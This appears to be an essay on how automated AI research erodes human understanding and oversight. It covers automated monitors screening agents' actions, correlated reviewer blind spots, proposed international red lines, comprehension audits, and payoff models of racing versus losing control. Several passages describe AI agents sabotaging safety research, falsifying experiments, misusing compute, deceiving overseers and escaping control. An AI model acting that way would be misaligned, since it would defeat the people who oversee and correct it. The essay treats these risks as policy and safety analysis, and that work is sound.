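When people cannot read everything, they can have AI systems read it for them. Anthropic does this for the roughly 30,000 agents on its internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. According to Mint, it checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 per billion. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

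It makes sense for people to spend their time on the most worrying cases, but AI systems choose which cases those are. Anthropic's staff also supervise agents in their daily work, so they see more than those 50. But someone who reads only the 50 can judge whether the alarms were justified, but cannot tell what the monitors missed. To find that out, people would have to read some of the transcripts that raised no alarm.

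An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read the code the first has written. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If that is typical of the company, the change happened very quickly.

An AI reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks and from other reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of flaws, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

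m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if their blind spots are identical. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the flaws the first missed. Two copies of the same model are likely to share more blind spots than two models from different developers, though even rival developers train on much of the same text. Human colleagues have common blind spots too, but adding a person to a group of AI reviewers at least adds a different kind of reader.

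Nobody has established how large the correlation is in automated AI research, and researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers. The steady revert rate at He and colleagues' company suggests that such reviewers can cope with ordinary software defects, at least in the short run. But the stakes are higher in judging whether a new model is safe. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Bodkin and colleagues add that monitoring also runs on software, which somebody has to understand. If AI systems write that software too, people who needed a monitor because they could not check the AI systems' work may end up trusting the monitor without being able to check it either.

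### Flaws that outlast their cause

An engineer who finds a bad change in ordinary software can usually undo it. This is harder in AI research, because a mistake in the data or the training procedure becomes part of the model and remains there after someone corrects the code. Bodkin and colleagues note that removing the mistake means retraining the model, and that developers may never detect it. The revert rate at a software company is therefore a poor guide to how an AI laboratory would fare with equally little human review.

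The flaw can also spread to later models. If a model generates training data for its successor, designs the successor's tests or reviews the results, its weaknesses may affect that work. This can happen without bad intent. An early experiment with a wrong conclusion could shape hundreds of later design choices, and reviewers who accepted the conclusion would see nothing odd in them. Clymer and colleagues also worry that AI agents with goals their developers did not intend might deliberately sabotage safety research in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert".

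Flaws can accumulate quickly when detection is poor. Suppose each generation of models adds ten flaws to those it inherits, and reviewers then find and remove a fixed share of the total. If they find half, the number remaining levels off at about ten. If they find only 5%, about 120 remain after twenty generations and the number is still growing. A laboratory could release several models without obvious trouble before there were enough flaws to matter.

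The illustration assumes that reviewers never improve, which may be too pessimistic, since each generation of AI systems could also be better at finding flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues think that safeguards will have to develop alongside the systems they protect against. They call making current AI systems follow instructions a "tame" technical problem, with clear criteria for success. They call steering a population of rapidly changing systems during a recursion a "wicked" problem, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. So even if a laboratory showed that its safeguards work on the present model, people would still have to keep understanding those safeguards as they changed.

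### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need practice as well as time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose abilities they no longer use. An operator who rarely does the work by hand still has to take over when something goes wrong, which is usually when the work is hardest.

Recent experiments summarized by Bodkin and colleagues lend this some support. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomized experiments with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving them significant time on average. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them.

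These results apply more directly to beginners than to experts. A researcher who has trained models for ten years will not forget how in a few months, and may use AI to explore questions she would otherwise have no time for. The greater danger may come when she is replaced, because if junior researchers mostly approve AI work, fewer of them will gain the experience they need to review it well. A laboratory might not notice for years, since it could still have the same number of reviewers.

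The decline is not inevitable. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Anthropic has also found that coding agents do more high-quality work for people who understand the task better, which gives companies a commercial reason to employ people with expertise. But that reason would weaken as agents came to set their own tasks, which is when human understanding would matter most for safety.

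### Why each step is tempting

If people must review all research, it can go no faster than they can read. In the first illustration, a laboratory that required a person to read every report would have to cut its output from 10,000 reports an hour to 500. A competitor whose staff read only 5% of its reports could produce twenty times as much. Much of the extra work might be redundant or wrong, and it would still have to wait for computing power, but few managers would want to defend giving up 95% of their laboratory's output.

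Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One professor predicted that once AI could run the whole research cycle, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". The 25 may not be typical, because the interviewers approached 182 people and found many participants through personal contacts. But Anthropic's account of its own bottleneck fits the first half of the professor's prediction, and there are signs of the second half. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, published a series of steps by which organizations adopt AI and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, people already manage by exception, stepping in only when something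 seems wrong. At step 4, AI systems also start most of the agents.

Human review can decline without any single step looking reckless. A manager might let AI reviewers approve routine changes first, then larger ones if nothing breaks, and each success makes the next step easier to defend. The usual performance measures encourage this. He et al. note that the company they studied judged its progress by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the decline in human review. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their research automation, but according to Bodkin et al., none of those figures measures whether staff understand the work.

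Competition can also make the models themselves harder to understand. OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, a more efficient design that runs a model's calculations through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. They said other companies were likely to copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. This is sensible, because no company can solve the problem by holding back alone.

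Companies have reasons to resist competitive pressure. A laboratory that trains a model on flawed research wastes expensive computing time, and one that loses track of its agents may cause an incident that damages its business. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing on safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint. It also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These measures show that competition does not eliminate caution, but a company could increase its spending on safety even as its employees came to understand less of its research.

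Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory's staff still understood its AI research. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a foreign government might see a laboratory's new products but not the systems that built them, and it might have even more trouble finding out how many of the staff could explain the work.

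### Understanding and its appearance

AI assistance might also help people understand more. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is important evidence that automating research can also make AI systems safer, because safety researchers are scarce and AI could do far more of their work than they have time for. It is weaker evidence that automation helps people understand AI systems, because a fix can work without anyone knowing why. People who do not know why a fix works will find it hard to predict when it will stop working.

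Interpretability research addresses comprehension more directly, by trying to establish what happens inside a trained model. Work such as that of Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) could eventually let people check a model's behavior without relying on what the model writes about itself. That would partly make up for Astra's written reasoning becoming harder to read. But as models grow, people will probably need AI systems to do much of the interpretability work too, and will then have to decide how much to trust the results.

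Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. One approach is to have a second AI system criticize the first one's work, so that a person can judge the criticism instead of finding every fault unaided. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge progress in limited settings but know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory relies on such methods in production. Laboratories do not publish everything they do, so undocumented cases may exist.

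Suppose an AI system condenses each report so well that each of the 500 readers can read 20 summaries an hour. They can now cover all 10,000 reports, and the laboratory can truthfully say that a person has looked at every one. But whether the readers understand the research depends on what the summaries leave out. If the summarizing system has the same blind spots as the researchers, the summaries will omit the flaws that readers most need to find.

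The laboratory could test this by having 50 people read full reports and compare them with the summaries. The other 450 would still cover 9,000 summaries an hour. If one summary in a hundred omitted something vital, the 50 readers would find such an omission about every two hours, and could then correct the system or stop trusting it. This is a small sacrifice for a much better grasp of the research, so it is reasonable to think that AI assistance can preserve real understanding.

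However, the comparison works only if the 50 can recognize a vital omission. People may lose that skill when AI does most of the work. Recognizing omissions also becomes harder as the research moves beyond what they learned to do themselves. A laboratory whose checkers had lost the skill would report fewer omissions, so it might look better run than one with skilled checkers. A rival government that counted reviewers and finished reviews could make the same mistake.

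## Human comprehension as the test for crossing the line

Rival states that want a red line against losing oversight of AI research have to agree on what the line forbids. The best-known proposals mostly require human approval, which a person can give without understanding the work.

### The Beijing wording

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. At the group's March 2024 meeting in Beijing, 24 experts signed a statement on red lines, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended.

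The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a laboratory could not avoid the rule by having one AI system build a different one, which is how automated research would normally work.

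The scientists required both approval and assistance from a person, but did not specify how much that person has to know or do. They also wrote about what a system is able to do, so on a strict reading a laboratory would cross the line by building a system that could improve itself unaided, even if it never let the system try. On a looser reading, the laboratory could keep such a system as long as its safeguards held. Rivals would have to agree on one reading, because a state enforcing the strict one would have to act much earlier.

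The statement's separate line on deception comes closer to a test of comprehension. It rules out AI systems that can consistently make their designers or regulators misunderstand how likely or able those systems are to cross the other lines. But it covers only misunderstanding that an AI system causes, so a laboratory would not cross it if its researchers simply stopped keeping up with the work.

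The scientists also put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A developer that did not understand its own systems would find this hard, so the statement arguably already requires some comprehension.

### From approval to understanding

Clymer and colleagues took up the Beijing red line in April 2025 and acknowledged that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors work at Western organizations such as Redwood Research and Chinese ones such as Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab.

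Automated research could become dangerous in two ways. As people hand over more of the work, AI agents with unintended goals could plant those goals in training data, falsify safety experiments or use the laboratory's computers for unauthorized research. AI could also improve too fast for governments and safety researchers to respond. An escaped or stolen model could then keep improving outside the laboratory.

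The paper recommends four safeguards. Before AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them, and establish that the systems are safe. The laboratory should also have reliable tools to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. Before AI agents can dramatically speed up progress toward catastrophic capabilities, developers should be ready to report severe new risks to their home governments quickly, and secure enough to prevent theft and escape.

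Only the requirement to understand helps with the gap in the Beijing wording. Clymer and colleagues want developers to "fully understand" how their models came about. Someone who merely knows the facts could list the data that went into a model, but could not explain why the team chose that data or what would probably change without it.

It is sensible to require human comprehension only of safety-critical details, since nobody could follow every small optimization. But somebody has to decide which details are critical, and engineers may not know in advance. The looped design of OpenAI's Astra, for example, was attractive for its efficiency, but experts worried about its effect on oversight.

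Clymer and colleagues also consider most research automated once a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This threshold measures dependence on AI, and a laboratory could reach it while its staff still understood everything important. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that Anthropic may be near or past the threshold. The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it would be a mistake to treat this one as a red line.

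### The Global Call's self-improvement line

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two nonprofits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Dan Hendrycks and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urge governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

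The campaign does not endorse specific lines, but its organizers give examples. One is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organizers credit this idea to Chinese and American scientists, but they changed the Beijing wording. They added "significantly", which exempts trivial improvements but requires some way to measure significance. They also dropped the requirement for human assistance, so a laboratory could comply by approving a long automated project once, at the start.

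Another of their examples is a "termination principle", which would ban AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them. Scientists from China and the West had already asked for something similar in the statement published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They recommended red lines that would require the immediate termination of an AI system and all its copies.

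### Four tests

These proposals suggest four different tests for whether a laboratory has crossed the line:

- An approval test requires a person with the authority to refuse to consent to each successor system.
- A participation test requires a person to do some of the research that produces the successor.
- A comprehension test requires the people responsible to be able to explain how the successor came about and why they expect it to behave as it does, and to check that explanation themselves.
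- A stopping test requires people to be able to halt the research and shut down the systems it has produced, even if those systems resist.

The participation test is the hardest to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that any account of autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much humans are involved and where. A person who chooses what to research and a person who replaces broken hardware both take part, but only the first has much influence over the result. The same vagueness affects the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

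Four hard cases show how much the tests differ. In the first, a manager approves every proposal from AI researchers without reading it. In the second, staff help build a successor AI system but understand it only through another AI system's explanation. In the third, a laboratory understands its research process completely but cannot stop it. In the fourth, people on a slow project approve each new model, supply some of the data and can switch everything off, but nobody knows why the designs work.

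| Case | Approval | Participation | Comprehension | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without reading | Passes | Fails if signing is all the person does | Fails | Passes if the off switch works |
| Successor explained only by another AI | Passes | Passes | Fails unless people can check the explanation | Passes if the off switch works |
| Understood but unstoppable process | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
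| Slow project nobody understands | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

All four laboratories pass the approval test, so it cannot tell a dangerous project from a safe one.

### Approval without reading

Suppose AI agents propose 200 changes a day to a successor's training, and a manager accepts them all with one click. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". This is slightly too strong, because requiring approval at least establishes who is responsible and gives the manager a chance to refuse. But it does not protect against a flaw the manager has not seen.

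Putting the manager closer to the work would not necessarily help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They also note that people tend to make routine decisions quickly and without much thought. A rule that required more signatures could therefore lead people to give each one less thought.

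### A successor explained by another AI

Everything the staff in this case know about the successor depends on the AI system that described it to them. They seem better placed than the manager because they have read that system's clear account and can answer questions about the successor. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns, on theoretical grounds, that an advanced AI could tell highly believable lies and fit them to the mental capacity of particular people. An honest explanation can also mislead people if it omits something vital.

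Longer explanations do not reliably improve comprehension. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats comprehension as the basis of meaningful human control, but notes that developers often provide more explanation than people can absorb. People may then give up trying to understand and either trust their intuition or follow the AI's advice blindly.

The staff should be allowed to rely on some explanations from AI, since scientists routinely rely on instruments and colleagues they cannot fully check. But they should be able to test an explanation against something else, not only repeat it. If the explanation is that a certain dataset makes the successor refuse dangerous requests, they could predict what would happen without that data, then train a smaller model without it and see. If their predictions are usually right, they have probably learned something about the successor.

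### A process that is understood but cannot be stopped

Someone who writes a computer virus may know every line of its code and still be unable to call it back. Similarly, a laboratory's engineers could be able to explain an entire automated research process and still lose control of it, if the laboratory spread it across thousands of outside computers and each copy could restore the others.

Engineers might have a reason to build an AI research process that is hard to stop, even if they understand it well enough to see the danger. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its AI research has an incentive to disperse the project and make it hard to shut down, and some of the same measures could make it harder for the state to stop its own project. A red line based on comprehension alone would permit this, so rivals would also need a test of whether the state can stop the project.

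A stopping test would not be enough by itself, however. Showing that a laboratory can shut down today's model is little evidence that it could shut down a successor that does not exist yet. The laboratory may discover that it cannot stop the successor only when it tries, and by then a threat can no longer prevent the loss of control. People will often stop understanding the system earlier, while they can still switch it off. A comprehension test is therefore more useful as a warning, while a stopping test is more useful as a minimum condition for letting the work continue.

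### A slow project that nobody understands

A slow project might have AI systems design one new model a year on modest hardware. The laboratory would fail the comprehension test, but it would have months to study each model before building the next, and outsiders would have time to notice problems. It would be hard to justify calling such a project an emergency, let alone attacking it.

The project could be unsafe even if it moves slowly, because flaws can accumulate from one model to the next without anyone noticing. It would be reasonable to require the laboratory to find out why its designs work before it builds much more capable ones. But the response to a failed comprehension test should depend on how fast the project is moving and how capable its systems are. A state that responded to every failure in the same way would have to threaten many harmless projects, and its rivals would soon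 stop believing its threats.

### Measuring the change between generations

Every leading laboratory would already fail a strict comprehension test, because nobody can fully explain why today's models behave as they do. If the red line required a full explanation, all sides would have crossed it before agreeing to it, and none could use it to warn the others.

Rivals could ask instead whether people understand each generation of models about as well as the one before. In an interview with Field and colleagues, a researcher at a leading AI company described three milestones in the loss of that understanding. First, people might lose any understanding of how a model works. Second, the model might stop reasoning in a form they can read. Third, it might do things so far beyond them that they could not follow even its best explanation, just as a ten-year-old could not follow an explanation of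 how a language model works. The decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra's written reasoning would count as a small step toward the second milestone.

Comparing each model only with the previous one allows small losses to add up. Suppose examiners score the staff's understanding of every new model, and the rule allows the score to fall by up to 5% each time. The score could fall to 60% of its original level after ten generations (0.95¹⁰) and 36% after twenty, without the laboratory breaking the rule. It would be safer to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models that existed when the rivals made their agreement.

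A baseline needs questions that still make sense when the technology changes. Bodkin and colleagues suggest some in their proposal for comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defense of a thesis. Auditors working inside a laboratory would choose an important piece of research and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting AI answer for them. Those people would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the decisions that led to it. They would also need to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis, but they would not have to explain the model's inner workings any better than the rest of the industry can.

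This last exemption makes the audits feasible, but if all the leading laboratories came to understand their models less well, the industry's standard would fall too and they could all still pass. A fixed baseline would close this loophole.

The audits need not cover all of a laboratory's research. If a share f of it would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

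1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, and that 90 would be needed if only 5% would. In their proposal, a failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work, and repeated failures bring tougher restrictions. This rule is reasonable within a laboratory, but a single failed audit would be a poor reason for one state to threaten another, because even a careful laboratory would fail occasionally. An international red line would have to concern repeated failures that a laboratory did not correct, or a refusal to be audited.

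No leading laboratory has yet tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading standards are immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, in which two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. Rival states should want to see that level of agreement before relying on the method, because a red line would be dangerous if two competent examiners could disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed it.

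### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, whose answers give some idea of how those in the field regard such lines. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues report that 20 of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, although Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk in one of the study's charts.

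The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favored some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. A few thought governments could easily draw a line in the wrong place. One said a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while a line drawn too late would be useless. Another, at a leading company, thought AI might pass a fixed threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly.

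A forecasting researcher identified a deeper problem, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, governments could forbid laboratories to let AI write more than 90% of their code. Compliance would be fairly easy to measure, but a laboratory could stay below 90% without understanding its research, or exceed 90% and still understand everything that mattered. A ban on "uncontrolled self-improvement" would describe the danger well but leave each laboratory to decide whether the description applied to it.

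A comprehension test is subject to this tension too. If a laboratory's future depends on an oral examination, its staff will prepare for it, and they may learn to answer the usual questions without understanding much else. Short notice and unexpected questions would make this harder but would not prevent it. Still, comprehension is a better compromise than most, because examiners would measure something close to what people are afraid of losing. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a crude rule that everyone can understand does have some merit. An examination is less crude but requires more trust in the examiner.

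The study is a limited guide to what rival states would accept. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so many of the answers concern domestic regulation rather than threats between states. The companies they counted as leading were all American, and only one of the quoted participants is identified as working in China. The interviews also predate much of the recent automation of AI research.

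### What comprehension offers rivals, and what it costs

The main advantage of comprehension as a criterion is that losing it endangers a project's builder as well as its rivals. The builder would probably be the first to suffer if its successor system behaved in a way that nobody expected.

A comprehension line would also leave states free to compete, using as many chips and AI agents as they liked, provided that people kept up with the results. But if people eventually could not follow even the best explanation of how AI systems worked, the line would start to limit how capable AI could be. A state that wanted superintelligence might accept the line now but abandon it at that point.

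The main drawback of this test is that outsiders cannot directly see whether builders understand their work. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists autonomous self-copying among its examples of possible red lines for AI behavior. Such copying may leave traces on a network, but a team that stops understanding its work may leave none. Satellites can show a datacenter's location and rough size, but not whether the staff of the laboratory using it understand their research.

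Rivals could also mean different things by the same words. In BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asks Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" over military AI. He warns that without a shared definition, both could claim to have such control while giving machines very different amounts of autonomy. The same could easily happen with "understanding", and even an honest laboratory may overestimate its own.

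Outsiders would therefore have to examine the people who do the research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes outside oversight as a way for people other than an AI system's developers and owners to understand how the system works and how it is used. But an examiner has to know a good deal about the research to judge whether an answer is right, and much of what the examiner learns would help a competitor. A state has good reason to refuse access to a rival's experts, and the rival has good reason to doubt any examiner the state chooses. Senior American officials already doubt that anyone could verify an AI agreement with China, according to the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). A promise to understand one's own research would be harder to verify than most.

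## How the risk of losing control changes the incentives to race

Even a red line that rivals could verify would fail if each preferred to cross it. People who think restraint is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, summarizes it as the belief that if "we" do not build the technology, "they" will, and that would be worse.

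According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This objection applies only to one state stopping alone. Whether two states could stop together depends partly on how much each fears losing control of its own project.

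### An illustrative model

A small model shows how that fear matters. Its numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Two equally advanced states each decide whether to hold or to race, which here means automating AI research without human oversight. If both hold, each gets 0. If one races alone, it loses control with probability p, in which case both states lose L. Otherwise it keeps control and gains W, while the other state loses S. Both states agree on the values of p, L, W and S. (In the earlier inequality for deterrence, p was instead the chance that a rival carries out a threat.)

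Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pL, which is positive only if

p < W/(W + L)

Suppose W and S are both 10 and L is 90. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10%. Suppose also that if both states race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of losing control is still p. The possible gain and loss of 10 cancel out on average, so each state expects −pL.

| The state | Its rival | Value to the state at p = 5% | Value to the state at p = 20% |
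|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds | +5 | −10 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holds | Races | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds, a state gets +5 by racing and 0 by holding. If its rival races, it gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding. Both therefore race, although both would do better if both held.

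At a 20% risk of losing control, the two states are in an assurance game. If one holds, the other would lose 10 by racing, so it should hold too. If they agree to hold, neither can gain by breaking the agreement, even if relations between them have not improved. In the inequality for deterrence, G (the payoff from going ahead undisturbed) has fallen from +5 to −10, so a threat is no longer needed to stop a state from racing if it expects its rival to hold.

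### When the rival races anyway

At a 20% risk of losing control, a state that expects its rival to race should still race too, because −18 is better than −26. Both figures include an expected loss of 18 (20% of 90), since the rival's project endangers both states whether or not the second one joins in. The remaining 8 is what a state can expect to lose by letting its rival race alone.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more complex model in which two players can each preempt the other. Tan describes a "suicide region", where competition makes rational players deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe becomes more severe. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

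This would weaken a red line that relies on a shared danger, but the danger cancels out only if the rival will race regardless. If the rival would hold back, the state creates the danger by racing and can avoid it by not racing. Tan's result therefore fits better when each rival expects to be beaten if it waits than when rivals can see that nobody has started.

Most states would be somewhere in between, unsure whether the rival will race. Let r be the probability that it does. At p = 20%, holding is worth −26r and racing is worth −10(1 − r) − 18r, so holding is better if r is below 5/9, or about 56%. If the risk of losing control were 12%, the state would hold only if r was below about 19%. At 50%, it would hold unless it was almost 90% sure that the rival would race. A greater shared danger therefore helps, because it lets a state hold despite more doubt about its rival.

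Tan proposes two remedies, making players liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. Between states, the threat of sanctions or sabotage could serve as a kind of liability. For holding to be the better choice even against a rival that races, the expected penalty must exceed 9.5 at p = 5% and 8 at p = 20%, so the greater danger only slightly reduces the threat needed. But for a state that expects its rival to hold, the same increase in danger reduces the necessary penalty from 5 to nothing. Above the threshold, reassuring a rival may therefore be more useful than threatening it more harshly. Sharing the prize would also help, since halving W and S would reduce the penalty needed against a racing rival at p = 20% from 8 to 4.

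### Whether a second racer adds to the risk

A second state joining the race might make it more dangerous. If the risk of losing control is q when both states race, each has an expected payoff of −90q. A state that holds while its rival races has an expected payoff of −26, so holding is better if q is above 26/90, or about 29%. To reach that threshold, the second state's entry would have to raise the risk by about nine percentage points.

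There are good reasons to expect racing to increase the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. They also expect competition to draw people and AI labor away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a race would leave little time to develop new methods of control as AI improves. These arguments cannot establish whether the increase would be two percentage points or twenty.

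The increase also depends on whether the two projects would fail independently. If they would, and each has a 20% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Racing against a racing rival would then be worth −32.4, and holding would be better even for a state that didn't trust its rival at all. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to mean this accumulation of risk when they compare several powers gambling in this way to "global Russian roulette".

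Full independence is unlikely, however. The laboratories use similar methods, so if one can control its systems, the other probably can too. The first to succeed might also stop the other project before it finished. If the two projects would always succeed or fail together, the second would add no risk, and the total would stay at 20%. The actual risk probably lies between 20% and the figure for full independence, as does the 29% that would make restraint safe without trust.

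### What the shared loss adds to a threat

At p = 20%, a state that holds while its rival races expects to lose 26, of which 18 comes from lost control (20% of 90) and 8 from the rival's dominance (80% of 10). The risk of losing control makes a threat to sabotage the rival's project more credible. Suppose sabotage would certainly stop the project, but the state would lose 15 to retaliation. A state that cared only about dominance would not carry out the threat, because it would lose 15 to avoid losing 8, but a state that also feared a loss of control would, because it would avoid losing 26. If the sabotage had only an even chance of working, it would prevent a loss of 13 on average, which is less than the 15 lost to retaliation, so the threat would no longer be credible.

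If the racer is a trusted ally, the 8 from dominance disappears but the 18 from loss of control remains. The loss-of-control argument would still give the government reason to spend up to 18 on stopping the project, while the dominance argument alone would give it none.

A state that is also racing gains much less from carrying out the same threat. Disabling its rival's project improves its own expected result by only 8, from −18 to −10, because its own project still carries a 20% risk. It would gain the same amount if it feared only dominance. If the two risks were independent, it would gain about 22, still less than the 26 gained by a state that holds. A government that wants others to believe it would act to prevent a loss of control therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to follow the same rule at home.

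### How the published models compare

The first formal model of this kind was "Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). As Roussel and colleagues describe it, competitors skimp on safety to win, and disaster becomes more likely when they know a lot about each other's progress. This complicates a red line, because inspectors who check whether people still oversee a laboratory's research may also reveal how close the race is.

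In that model, losing control of AI can be no worse for a state than complete subordination to its rival. Setting L to 10 in the illustration has a similar effect. The threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and at p = 20% racing alone is worth +6, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma again. A pessimistic result therefore depends partly on treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad.

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence able to defeat every other army could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control of it. An AI system would also probably provide such an advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which would make it harder to control. In the illustration, a state that assumes a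 very large W must therefore also assume a large L and a high p. If W, S and L all double, the threshold stays at 10%.

The risk of losing control is a strong argument against the claim that the prize for winning the race is too big to forgo. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race only 1. However, their result does not rest on loss of control alone, because they also count war and the concentration of power at home among the dangers of racing.

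Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 to account for catastrophic risks. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because, like Wildeford and Delaney, they doubt that a lead would be decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only narrowly true. In their revised table, racing is as good as holding if the rival holds and better if the rival races, so a state never does worse by racing. The risk of catastrophe should also lower the value of racing alone, since a single project can escape control. The two acknowledge in a note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination, but their tables leave this difference out.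 Including it would bring the value of racing alone below 3 and produce a true assurance game.

They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that a state that starts racing can convince its rival that racing is necessary.

The published model closest to the illustration is by Roussel and colleagues. They assume that a racing state has a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they allow the harm from a catastrophe, C, to exceed the value of a safe win. They calculate how large C must be for a state to pause if its rival pauses, and how large for it to pause even if its rival races.

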